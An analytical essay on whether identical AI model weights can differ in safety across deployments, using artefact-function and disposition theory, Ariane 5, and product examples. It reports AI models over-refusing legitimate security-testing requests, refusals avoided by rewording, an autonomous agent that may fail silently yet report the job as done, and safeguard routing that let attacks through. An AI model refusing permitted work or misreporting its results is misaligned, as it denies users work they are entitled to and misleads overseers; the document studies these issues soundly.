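Suppose a model usually refuses to write code that exploits a software flaw. A developer puts the model in a public chatbot and in a tool for security testers, who attack their own systems, with permission, to check whether a repair worked. Someone asks each product for a demonstration attack on a known flaw.

The chatbot cannot identify who is asking. If ψ is its capacity to help the public without helping attackers, the explanation of ψ relies partly on the weights' capacity to decline dangerous requests, so declining is one of the weights' functions in the chatbot. In the testers' tool, ψ is the capacity to show whether a repair works. The explanation then relies on the weights' capacity to write the demonstration, while refusing contributes nothing to ψ and often prevents it.

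Suppose, for illustration, that each product receives 1,000 such requests and refuses 900. If 100 of the chatbot's requests come from attackers and the refusals fall evenly, the chatbot blocks 90 requests from attackers and 810 from other people, which may be justified. If the tool's owner vets its users and only one of the tool's requests comes from an attacker, the same refusal rate blocks at most one attacker's request and at least 899 legitimate ones.

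Companies already treat the two kinds of user differently. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the default GPT-5.5 declines to write a demonstration attack and offers safer help, but it writes the attack under the looser safeguards OpenAI gives verified defenders. GPT-5.5-Cyber is even more permissive, but OpenAI trained it to be, so it is a poor example of the same weights in a different product. Some of OpenAI's security partners had run into problems with refusals by earlier GPT models, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

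*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help with cyber defence. The 2,390 requests came from a contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall, counting deflections and vague advice as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malicious software, but zero for reading activity logs. Newer models may do better, and the researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, a rough method.

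The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned authorisation or the contest, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove these statements, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Refusing more often in response to such statements makes some sense in a public chatbot, where an attacker can type the same words, but it is a defect in a tool whose owner has already checked the users.

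The 2023 reply offers a way to describe that defect. The tool should work when an authorised tester asks in ordinary words. If it works only after the tester finds a wording that avoids a refusal, it needs an extra trigger and is malfunctioning by the tool's standard. A person can try again with different words, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent may fail silently and report the job as done. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals of harmful requests. Campbell and colleagues recommend that evaluators also measure refusals of legitimate requests and how those refusals affect the work.

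## Function as intended use, and what happens when a thing is repurposed

Causal-role accounts of function don't distinguish the fraudsters' program from the homework tutor, because they leave out what people want a system for. Theories of artefacts, meaning things that people make for practical purposes, take this into account. The simplest holds that an artefact's function is whatever its designer, maker or user intends it to do. This is close to common sense, but it doesn't settle whose intentions count when they conflict, or whether any intention will do. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The result is not a spacecraft, because matchsticks could never make one. So an artefact's function depends partly on what it can do, and not only on what someone intends.

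### Use plans and the ICE theory

The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas provide that support by starting with actions. A use plan is a series of considered actions, at least one of which involves handling an object, that someone takes to reach a goal. To make fresh coffee, for example, a person puts water in the pot, fills a filter with ground coffee, and so on. *Developing Plans of Use* (Vermaas and Houkes 2003) therefore describes engineers as starting from users' goals and developing plans for reaching them.

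Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, then define functions relative to these plans. They call their theory ICE because it combines elements of the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories, the last being their name for etiological ones. Let a be a person, x an item, φ something that x can do, p a use plan for x, and A an account, meaning whatever evidence or explanation the person can give. Then a justifiably ascribes the capacity to φ to x as its function, relative to p and A, exactly when:

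1. (I) a believes that x can φ, and that p leads to its goals partly because x can φ;
2. (C) a can justify these beliefs on the basis of A; and
3. (E) a has passed on p and these beliefs to other people, or has received p along with testimony that its designer holds them.

The last condition also requires that somebody chose the object for a role in the plan and told others about it. Houkes and Vermaas use this condition to distinguish a car's function of carrying people from the noise it makes.

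They had material objects in mind and do not discuss safety evaluations, so applying the conditions to a language model extends their theory. For the nurses' dose assistant, the plan might be to type a question, read the dose, compare it with the patient's chart and confirm it. The company's engineers believe that the weights can produce correct doses and that the plan works partly for that reason. They justify these beliefs with test results and explain the plan to the nurses, who can rely on what the engineers tell them.

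A safety evaluation is then part of the account A, and it justifies a belief about a particular plan. Results from the bare API don't justify the belief that the nurses' plan will succeed unless someone adds evidence about the list of medicines, the questions nurses ask and the mistakes they catch.

A person can ascribe a function to something that is broken, because the beliefs involved must be justified but may be false. De Ridder saw a problem with cases where the person knows it is broken. If a practical joker removes the microphone from a phone and its owner finds out, the owner no longer believes that the phone can transmit speech, so the phone seems to lose its function. De Ridder therefore lets the owner believe either that the phone can transmit speech or that it *should* be able to, given what its designers communicated. This "should" is stronger than an expectation from experience.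 A parent whose car has always sent a child to sleep may be surprised when it doesn't, but has no claim against the carmaker, whereas a nurse whose assistant states a wrong dose has a complaint because the company told her what the product was for.

### Proper and accidental use

A screwdriver will open a tin of paint, but that isn't what screwdrivers are for. Houkes and Vermaas call a use effective if the plan behind it is a rational way to reach the goal, and proper if it follows a plan that society has institutionalised, typically because recognised designers made and communicated it. Opening the tin is effective but not proper. Use can also be proper but ineffective if the designers made a mistake, which is roughly how Houkes and Vermaas account for malfunction.

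Accidental functions are the more temporary ones that things acquire when people use them in other ways. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, give the examples of standing on a chair to change a light bulb, which draws mild disapproval at most, and ramming a shopfront with a car, which is a crime. They also count inventive users as designers, because such users design use plans too. Alexander Graham Bell designed one when he developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, and so did the later engineers who adapted it for general communication and some parents who now use a telephone to listen to their sleeping children.

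Whether a use is proper affects who is responsible for the result. Scheele (2006) argues in *Social Norms in Artefact Use* that a driver whose car won't start may blame the manufacturer or a mechanic, while someone who stands on a swivel chair and falls off has only themselves to blame. By that reasoning, an adult who asks the homework tutor for a drug dose has taken on the risk. But any resulting injury is just as bad, and a developer can easily predict that some people will ask. Whether a use is proper is therefore more helpful for assigning responsibility than for deciding what evaluators should test.

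### When a new use becomes a proper function

Etiological theories separate proper from accidental functions by asking what effect earlier copies were reproduced for. In 2003, Vermaas and Houkes argued that this approach works much better for organisms than for artefacts. They said a theory of artefact functions should separate lasting proper functions from passing accidental ones, allow for malfunction, demand some support for ascribing a function, and give the right functions to new inventions. *Technical Functions* also uses these four requirements.

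Inventions are the main difficulty for theories that base function on reproduction alone. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga gives the example of the first zip, whose function was to join two pieces of clothing even though it wasn't copied from anything that had done so. Millikan can reply that the inventor's intention gave the zip a derived function, but then the explanation relies on intentions.

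Beth Preston had proposed a different combination in 1998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, her pluralism gives artefacts both proper functions, which come from a history of selection and reproduction, and system functions, which are causal roles of the kind Cummins described. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but it can also have the system function of serving as a saucer under a potted plant or, in a stack, pressing water out of tofu. Preston doesn't make intentions a separate source of functions, because she thinks people get their intentions from the same culture that reproduces the objects. For example, people can intend to put a plate under a potted plant only if their culture has both.

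Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replied to Vermaas and Houkes that their own theory fails to separate proper from accidental functions. She suspected that their requirements were inconsistent and recommended dropping the requirement about inventions to preserve the social side of artefact function. She has a point, because if any one person's plan can create a function, the theory needs a further basis for counting one plan as proper. Houkes and Vermaas look for that basis in social institutions, which brings their view somewhat closer to hers.

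Giving up the requirement would create a problem for new AI products, however. When the first hospital installs the dose assistant, no earlier copy has succeeded at anything in a hospital. On Preston's theory, the assistant would have at most a system function there, and Cummins's definition does not allow for malfunction. Yet the hospital needs to know from the first day what counts as a failure.

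A related problem is what Preston calls phantom functions, which belong to things that could never perform them, such as a talisman made to ensure fertility. The talisman's function can't come from a history of working or from a causal role it plays now, so neither half of her theory seems to cover it. Theories based on intentions can cover it, and under them a buyer can also complain that a safety filter that blocks nothing is broken.

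Philosophers also disagree about when a repeated new use becomes a thing's proper function. Frequent use alone is not enough. Eaton's *Artifacts and Their Functions* (2020) cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten was used to hold papers together, though that is still what paper clips are for. For Eaton, as for Preston, proper function depends on why people keep reproducing the thing. Breeders first gave the Basset Hound long ears to trap scent but now keep them because they look appealing, so the ears have a new proper function but the same shape. Cigarette-lighter sockets in cars have likewise become mainly a source of power for other devices.

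Scheele instead bases proper function on social enforcement. People routinely stand on chairs, but this has not become a proper function of chairs, because it brings no special rights or obligations. He thinks that if everyone adopted a new use and came to accept it as the normal one, the proper function would soon change, whatever the designer intended. He also allows that an artefact can have different proper functions for different groups of users.

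The two tests could give different results for the same AI product. Suppose nurses start looking up doses on a general chat site, and the company keeps the site's medical features because nurses pay for them. By Eaton's test, stating doses is becoming one of the site's proper functions. By Scheele's test, that use is still accidental if the company's terms forbid it and no hospital has approved it. Such a use deserves evaluators' attention because the company profits from it while nobody has accepted a duty to show that it is safe.

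Artiga's account of artefact function combines reproduction with intention. In a paradigm case, people have reproduced things of that type partly because those things did F, and someone with control over the item designs it, makes it or intends to use it to do F. The nurses' use of the chat site might meet both conditions, even though the company's terms forbid it. That use would then be a function of the site in the fullest sense, but who is responsible for it would remain open.

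### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* offers a simpler, intention-based account of function for AI systems. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training task was to predict the next token.

The account also covers parts that nobody understands. A component has the deployment function F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea. Forming the plates was the minerals' function because it helped the concrete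 do that. The reply to Hurshman is that engineers need intentions only for the whole system, not beliefs about its parts.

The account resembles Cummins's, except that people's purposes determine which capacity matters. Because the system is supposed to do something, a part that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning, whereas Cummins could say only that its causal role had changed.

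The abstract is about what a network's internal states represent, such as whether a pattern of activity stands for grapefruit or only for the word, and does not cover safety. When applied to certificates, the "or" in "design, deploy or use" raises the problem of the fraudsters' program again, because it means that anyone who uses a chatbot to deceive people gives it the function of deceiving them. The distinction between proper and accidental use gives a regulator a reason to rank the function the designers gave the chatbot above the one the fraudsters gave it.

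### The use plan of a general-purpose model

The tutor, the dose assistant and the server agent share the same weights, and a use plan for those weights is harder to find. Houkes and Vermaas meet a similar problem with mobile phones and electronic organisers, which have a place in "many determinate use plans, or none clearly".

One possible answer is that the weights have no use plan. A file of numbers comes with no goal or series of actions, and in ICE terms something without a plan has no function and cannot malfunction. An evaluator could report what the weights can do, but not whether they work. This view is reasonable for the weights by themselves, but less so once a developer offers them through an API with instructions and a usage policy, because the developer has communicated at least part of a plan.

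The plan might instead be a single, very broad one, in which the user writes a request in ordinary language, reads the reply, checks it and acts on it. This is close to how developers present their chat products, and it would let one certificate cover many tasks. But "getting help" is too vague a goal to settle what counts as failure. For example, it doesn't determine whether the model should state a dose or decline to. The plan also assumes a user who can check the reply, as a nurse with a list of medicines often can but a ten-year-old who believes every wrong answer can't.

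The remaining possibility is that each product has its own plan. The company that builds the tutor is a designer in Houkes and Vermaas's sense, even if it never changes the model's weights, because it works out how pupils should use the tutor and tells them. In their example of aspirin, people take an occasional high dose to relieve pain and a daily low dose to prevent blood clots, so the same tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in the other. Evidence that an occasional high dose is safe does not show that years of daily low doses are safe.

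This answer is the best of the three for judging failures because it explains why refusing to state a dose is right for the tutor but wrong on the ward. The broad plan is still useful for describing what the developer offers to companies that build products. Those companies use the weights under one plan, and their customers use the products under another.

Houkes and Vermaas admit that they have no exact criterion for telling one plan from another. It is unclear, for example, whether dipping a tea bag in a cup for a moment and leaving it in a pot are different uses in any sense that matters. It is similarly unclear whether a developer who rewords a system prompt has created a new plan. Houkes and Vermaas do not propose a rule for certification, but condition C suggests a practical one, which is to treat a plan as new when the old evidence no longer justifies the belief that it will work.

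### The loss of Ariane 5

Engineers broke that rule with the European rocket Ariane 5, which exploded on its first flight on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), traces the loss to guidance equipment that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4.

An inertial reference system measures a rocket's movements and orientation and sends the measurements to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

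The fault was in a routine that aligns the unit before lift-off and has no use once the rocket is moving. On Ariane 4, engineers let the routine run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that they could restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The routine therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of the flight.

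The failure then took less than three seconds:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so a number in the alignment routine that depends on this speed grew much larger than it ever had before.
2. The software tried to convert the number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
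3. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The standby unit stopped 36.7 seconds after the start of the main engine's ignition sequence, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.
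5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, began to break up at about 39 seconds, and destroyed itself as designed.

The engineers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4's flight path.

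Tests could have exposed the problem, since the unit's software failed in the same way when investigators later ran it with data from the actual flight. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 would demand, but never with Ariane 5's flight path, because the partners had agreed to leave the path out of the unit's specification. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units already qualified. Lions and colleagues call it a definite risk to assume that separate qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated such critical equipment.

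It is less obvious that the unit malfunctioned. Under Millikan's copying clause, its function was to supply flight data, because earlier units had done so on Ariane 4. Ariane 5's path was outside the conditions in which those units had succeeded, so the unit resembles a working lamp that fails under water. But the engineers also produced this unit to guide Ariane 5. That gave it a derived function it could not perform, so by that standard it was defective from the start.

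On Cummins's definition, the unit never had the function of guiding Ariane 5 through the whole ascent, because it lacked the capacity to do so. The 2023 refinement of causal-role functions allows a different answer. The unit could have done the job if someone had switched off the alignment routine at lift-off, as the inquiry later recommended. Because it needed this extra trigger, it malfunctioned by Ariane 5's standard, though not by Ariane 4's.

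According to the ICE theory, the mistake was in the engineers' reasoning. They had good evidence that the unit would work in Ariane 4's use plan, but too little to justify believing it would work in Ariane 5's, so their ascription of the function fails condition C. A customer with a satellite on board could still have relied on the engineers' word and justifiably said that the unit malfunctioned. This description seems the most informative because it explains both the customer's complaint and what the engineers should have done differently. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) disagrees with the inquiry's diagnosis and treats the loss as a problem of system engineering, which also shifts attention from the software to the decision to reuse it.

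Judged by its deployment function, the unit malfunctioned, because people deployed it to guide Ariane 5 and it failed to do so. Its alignment routine did nothing to guide Ariane 5 after lift-off, so the routine had no deployment function there and could not malfunction. Yet it destroyed the rocket. The homework tutor's weights may similarly contain an ability to attack software, which contributes nothing to teaching. An evaluator who tested only the parts and abilities that the tutor needs would miss it.

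## Whether identical weights can differ in safety

The guidance units on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 had practically the same design, but they destroyed the rocket only on Ariane 5. The unit could be described as safe on one rocket and dangerous on the other, or as having a flaw on both that Ariane 4's slower flight never exposed. The same two descriptions are possible for the homework tutor and the server agent, which contain exact copies of one model. Which description is right depends on whether safety is intrinsic, so that all perfect duplicates share it, or extrinsic, so that duplicates in different surroundings can differ in it. A person's height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is extrinsic, because it can change when someone taller walks in.

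### Lewis's principle

Safety seems to be a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. The standard example is fragility. In 1997 David Lewis held that exact intrinsic duplicates under the same laws of nature "are disposed alike" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*, 2006). If a glass would shatter when struck, so would an atom-for-atom copy of it, wherever the copy was. Lewis mentions the laws of nature because under different laws the copy might bend and spring back.

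Lewis's principle can be applied to AI, though he was not writing about it. Two copies of a model's weights, run on the same network design, count as duplicates. If safety is a disposition and all dispositions are intrinsic, every copy is equally safe, and one certificate could cover every product that contains the model.

### The key, the bag and the city

Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that perfect duplicates can differ in them. One of her examples, taken from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key that opens a certain front door. When the owner changes the lock, the key loses its disposition to open that door, though nothing about the key itself has changed.

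A body's weight is another example. Its mass m is intrinsic, but its weight W = mg also depends on the local strength of gravity g. A six-kilogram bag presses on a scale with a force of about 59 newtons on Earth and 10 on the Moon. McKitrick also discusses a city that bombers could destroy. If someone builds a defence system outside the city that shoots down every hostile aircraft, the city is no longer vulnerable to air attack, even though nothing inside the city has changed.

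Defenders of Lewis's principle can reply that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that the key keeps this disposition when the owner changes the lock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reply to George Molnar. Shoemaker himself thought being able to open his front door was not a genuine property of the key.

McKitrick rejects such replies. She looks for four marks of a disposition: a characteristic manifestation, circumstances that would typically bring it about, a conditional that is typically true of things with the property, and a plainly dispositional name. Like fragility, vulnerability has a manifestation (suffering harm), circumstances that bring it about (an attack) and a matching conditional. A critic who excludes it only because it is extrinsic is assuming that dispositions must be intrinsic, which is the point in dispute.

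### Park's reply

In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) argues that all dispositions are intrinsic. By his definition, an object has a disposition if and only if, under some condition, it would interact with another object in a certain way and both objects would change. When a hammer hits a glass, for example, the glass breaks and the hammer gets a few scratches. This definition excludes the visibility of Saturn, another of McKitrick's examples, because seeing Saturn changes the astronomer but not the planet.

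Park points out that an object can have a disposition without displaying it. He argues that the key can still open the door in the relevant sense, because it would if someone put the old lock back. Similarly, he argues that the city is still vulnerable, because it would be if someone destroyed its defences.

Park's reasoning attributes dispositions too freely. It implies that nearly every key has the disposition to open a given door, since a key cut for another house would open it if the owner fitted a matching lock. And a city that would be vulnerable without its defences may not be vulnerable now. The same reasoning would make any set of weights safe, since the weights would do no harm inside a scaffold that blocked all their output.

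Park also argues that extrinsic dispositions have no causal power on McKitrick's own account, and that we therefore have no reason to believe in them. But in the sentence he quotes, she says only that one common defence of the causal power of dispositions, which identifies them with intrinsic properties, is not available for extrinsic dispositions.

In his last argument, Park imagines a universe containing only a glass. The glass seems fragile, but he thinks McKitrick's definition implies that it isn't, because nothing there could strike it. She can answer that her marks concern what would typically happen to fragile things. She also needs only some dispositions to be extrinsic, and fragility need not be one of them.

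Park is right that changing a model's deployment doesn't change its weights. An evaluator could study the weights and work out every deployment in which the model would be safe, but would have to look at a particular deployment to know whether it is one of them.

### The non-identifiability argument

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue for a similar conclusion about AI. They use the idea of identifiability, which comes from statistics: a quantity is identifiable if the data being collected could in principle settle its value. Their argument has these steps:

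1. A deployed system's behaviour B depends on the model's weights M, the scaffold S and the deployment context C, so B = f(M, S, C).
2. Two deployments can have the same M but a different S.
3. Such deployments can behave differently in ways that matter for alignment.
4. A test of M alone gives the same result for both, because M is the same.
5. So a test of M alone cannot settle how either one behaves, unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.
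6. In practice, S and C usually vary and usually matter.
7. So a test of M alone does not usually support claims about how a deployed system behaves.

The two imaginary clinical products described earlier support the claim that the same weights can behave differently. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other doesn't answer until it knows more about the patient. Anthropic found a real difference of this kind when it tested Fable and Mythos 5.1. The models gave far fewer harmful replies when testers added the chat site's system prompt.

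The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that weights have no safety properties of their own. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that model-level properties are still worth testing. Someone who knows a bag's mass can work out its weight if they also know the local gravity. In the same way, if testers knew how a model behaves with every scaffold in every context, a buyer who knew their own S and C could work out B.

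It is also unclear how to test a model alone. Even a bare test uses some settings, so every test measures the model together with the tester's own scaffold and context. Testers can repeat the test with other scaffolds and learn more each time about how the results depend on the setup.

A certificate may not need to identify the particular scaffold and context in which a model will be used. An engineer can certify a bridge without knowing what each lorry weighs, provided that no lorry exceeds the limit. Similarly, a tester could certify a model if its behaviour stayed within acceptable limits for every scaffold and context that the certificate covered.

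One measurement on Earth is enough to predict a bag's weight on the Moon, because gravity affects every body by the same simple rule. No such rule is known for language models, so the comparison with weight has an important limit. In an experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, one scaffold greatly improved how well one model helped users check its answers, but had no measurable effect on another model. A buyer therefore can't measure the benefit of a scaffold on one model and add it to another model's score.

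### What the weights settle

The formula can make the comparison between mass and weight more exact, though this goes beyond what Vishwarupe and colleagues argue. Since models choose words partly at random, B is best understood as the probabilities of the possible responses. Let K be a stated set of pairs of scaffolds and contexts. A model is safe across K when

f(M, S, C) is acceptable in C, for every pair (S, C) in K.

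All exact copies of the weights have the same f, so either all of them are safe across K or none are. Whether a copy is safe where it now runs also depends on its current S and C. A developer could make the homework tutor unsafe by rewriting its system prompt, without changing the weights.

A claim that names the circumstances, such as "opens locks of this type" or "safe across the set of circumstances K", describes an intrinsic disposition, while one that refers to whatever the circumstances happen to be describes an extrinsic one. This distinction removes much of the disagreement between Lewis and McKitrick, at least for safety certificates. Buyers want to know whether the product will be safe where they use it, and they can learn that from a certificate for K only if their own scaffold and context are in K.

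The certificate also has to describe K without referring to current practice. If K is "all the scaffolds our customers use", it changes whenever a customer builds something new. A model could then stop being safe across K even though nobody had changed it.

Testers can't try every pair in a large K, so they usually report a rate. Some philosophers define dispositions similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manley and Wasserman proposed in 2008 that an object has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. On this definition, one thing can be more fragile than another, but it is hard to say how much each case should count.

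The same problem affects safety rates. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in 99.9% of tutoring cases and 90% of server cases. Its overall rate is 98.9% if nine-tenths of the test cases are about tutoring, and 91.0% if nine-tenths are about servers. Both figures are correct for the same weights, so a buyer can learn little from a rate unless the tester also reports the mix of cases.

Even a complete account of B would not be enough to determine how much harm a system does. Suppose the nurses' assistant tells them to draw up 2 ml of a drug, which is correct for vials containing 5 mg per ml. If the hospital's supplier switches to vials containing 10 mg per ml and nobody updates the assistant, the same reply leads to a dose of 20 mg instead of 10, even though the weights, the scaffold, the nurses, their task and the checks on their work have not changed. A careful certificate would also list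 such outside conditions, but nobody could list them all.

### Masks

If a model gives a safe reply in a test, it may have no disposition to give a dangerous one, or something may have stopped that disposition from showing. A glass wrapped in packing material would not break if someone struck it, but most people would still call it fragile. The packing is a mask, a factor that stops a disposition from showing without removing it. The glass is a counterexample to what philosophers once widely assumed, that an object is disposed to do something in given circumstances exactly when it would do it if those circumstances occurred.

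In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2007) contrast masks with finks, which remove a disposition before it can act. Their example is a household fire that would burn down the building if it got too hot. A sprinkler that puts the fire out in time is a fink. Steel plates that drop around the fireplace are a mask, because the fire burns as strongly as before but can't spread.

Lewis preferred to avoid masks. He suggested saying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, which lets us deny that it is disposed to break when struck. But an unpacked duplicate clearly is disposed to break when struck, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the denial conflicts with Lewis's own principle that duplicates have the same dispositions. Anyone who accepts the principle should say that the packed glass is still disposed to break when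 struck. By the same reasoning, putting weights behind a filter doesn't change their dispositions, though it may make the whole product much safer.

### Masks inside the object

Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the object itself. Handfield and Bird say that a lasting one can't. They compare Joon, who is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to milky drinks, with Jim, whose body makes lactase. Joon is still lactose intolerant when the added enzyme prevents discomfort. Jim's enzyme is part of him, so he doesn't have the disposition at all, rather than having one that is masked.

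Handfield and Bird allow that temporary masks may be different. In Michael Fara's example, someone who gets a stomach ache from lemons prevents it by drinking milk first. Fara thinks the person still has the disposition while the milk is working, but would lose it after an operation that prevented the aches permanently. Handfield and Bird doubt that the milk is intrinsic to the person, since a thing can be inside something without being intrinsic to it, as a person is in an office.

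Ashwell (2010) argues in *Superficial Dispositionalism* that anyone who accepts masks and thinks typical dispositions are intrinsic should also accept that masks can be inside the object. In *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution*, Johansen (2025) recounts one of Ashwell's examples, a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow the berry safely while its skin is whole, but it is already poisonous, and peeling it only exposes the poison.

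Handfield and Bird respond to such cases by asking exactly which object has the disposition. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down. Suppose a fail-safe mechanism drops boron rods into the pile whenever radiation gets too high. The uranium by itself is still disposed to melt down, but the combination of uranium, rods and a working fail-safe isn't. Similarly, the flesh of the berry might be poisonous while the whole berry is not.

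Ashwell replies that an object can't always be divided so neatly. She imagines a sour fruit containing a protein that stops it from tasting sour. Every part of the fruit may contain the protein, and removing the protein might change the fruit so much that it would no longer be sour. In that case, the sourness can't belong to a protein-free part.

### Filters and refusal training

An output filter is part of the configured system but not of the weights. Suppose the weights write instructions for making a weapon and a filter deletes them before the user sees them. For the weights, the filter is a mask, like the steel plates around the fire, and someone who copies only the weights does not get the filter. The configured system is more like the uranium with its rods and fail-safe, because it lacks the disposition to give users those instructions, provided the filter works. A tester can therefore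 truthfully call the product safe in this respect and its weights unsafe.

A system prompt is outside the weights and affects how the model responds only while it is present. But a company that always supplies the same prompt has made it a lasting part of its product.

Refusal training is different because it changes the weights. A developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, and every exact copy inherits the result. If the weights reliably refuse such requests, Handfield and Bird's view implies that they have no disposition to comply, just as Jim isn't lactose intolerant. On Ashwell's view, they might have that disposition, with the refusals masking it.

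Most safety decisions depend less on which view is right than on what would make the model stop refusing. If it complies with a reworded request, both sides can agree that its weights are disposed to comply with *that* request. If further training makes it stop refusing, the new weights aren't identical to the old ones, and a certificate for the old weights doesn't apply to them.

Handfield and Bird also distinguish dispositions from capacities. Someone may be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke. A model that always declines to write attack software may likewise be capable of writing it. Reporting its refusals therefore does not replace testing its capabilities, especially if others can retrain the weights.

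Refusal training can support a safety claim about the weights, but a filter can support one only about products that include it. Because trained refusals are part of the weights, they also occur in products where they are unhelpful, such as a tool for authorised security testers. A developer can remove a filter from such a tool more easily than they can remove trained refusals from the weights.

### How Claude Fable 5 routes requests

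In the system card for the June launch, Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, which implies that they share the same weights. As noted earlier, Anthropic says explicitly that the September pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, share the same weights.

The June safeguards are outside the weights. Nachez writes in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes them as a configuration layer that it applies when the model runs. Fable 5 sends certain risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A security researcher who asks for a working attack on a software flaw may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 in Fable, but from the stronger model in Mythos.

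A mask blocks a response after something has triggered it, as packing stops a struck glass from breaking. In Fable 5, a request that the safeguards send elsewhere never triggers a response from the main weights, so this routing isn't quite a mask for those weights. It is more like locking the glass in a cupboard. For the product as a whole, though, the user's request is a trigger, and the routing helps determine the response.

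In the formula B = f(M, S, C), Fable's scaffold S contains a second model, Opus 4.8, with its own weights. When the safeguards send a request to Opus 4.8, the answer is generated without the main weights M, so testing M more thoroughly can't show how the product handles such requests.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports different scores for the September pair on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks for AI agents. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The listed subjects included physics simulation and formal proofs, but not cybersecurity. These scores measure ability rather than safety, but they show that a result for the weights alone may not be accurate for a product that contains them.

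The routing can also make a product less aligned. According to the system card that paddo quotes, Fable 5.1 with its fallback models "measures slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone". Anthropic says this is because the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. In one of Anthropic's attack-resistance tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through an answer from the fallback model.

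Fable 5.1 isn't necessarily the more dangerous product. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 is too weak to complete the high-risk requests, and a weak model that tries to help an attacker may do less harm than a strong model that occasionally succeeds. To judge this, a buyer would need to know which requests Opus 4.8 receives, how often it answers them and how useful its answers are to an attacker.

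## Which dangers can be judged without knowing the use

To compare Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, a buyer has to know who sends requests to each product and what they do with the answers. If every danger depends on use in this way, testers can't call a model safe or unsafe until someone names a use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) come close to that view in *AI safety is not a model property*, where they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about safety by looking at a model alone.

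### The ordinary-looking e-mail

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a model's response leads to harm usually depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model usually can't see what that is, and an attacker can make sure that it doesn't.
3. So the model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one.
4. So a developer who relies on the model's refusals will block harmless requests, let through harmful ones, or both.

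Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an e-mail that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The e-mail may mention only an urgent deadline and an attached file, as many honest e-mails do. The danger is in the attachment, which the fraudster doesn't need to show the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing e-mail would be to make it refuse to write e-mails at all, which would make it useless for marketing and much else.

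They make the same point about disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading posts on social media contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could therefore ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context afterwards. On biological weapons, they say the information is already on the internet and the hard steps are practical, such as growing cells without killing them. Most questions a terrorist would ask along the way are ordinary biology questions.

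Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. Mail scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company can also review a customer's account later, and a reviewer who reads hundreds of requests from that customer has much more information than a model that judges each request as it arrives.

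### Exceptions and limits

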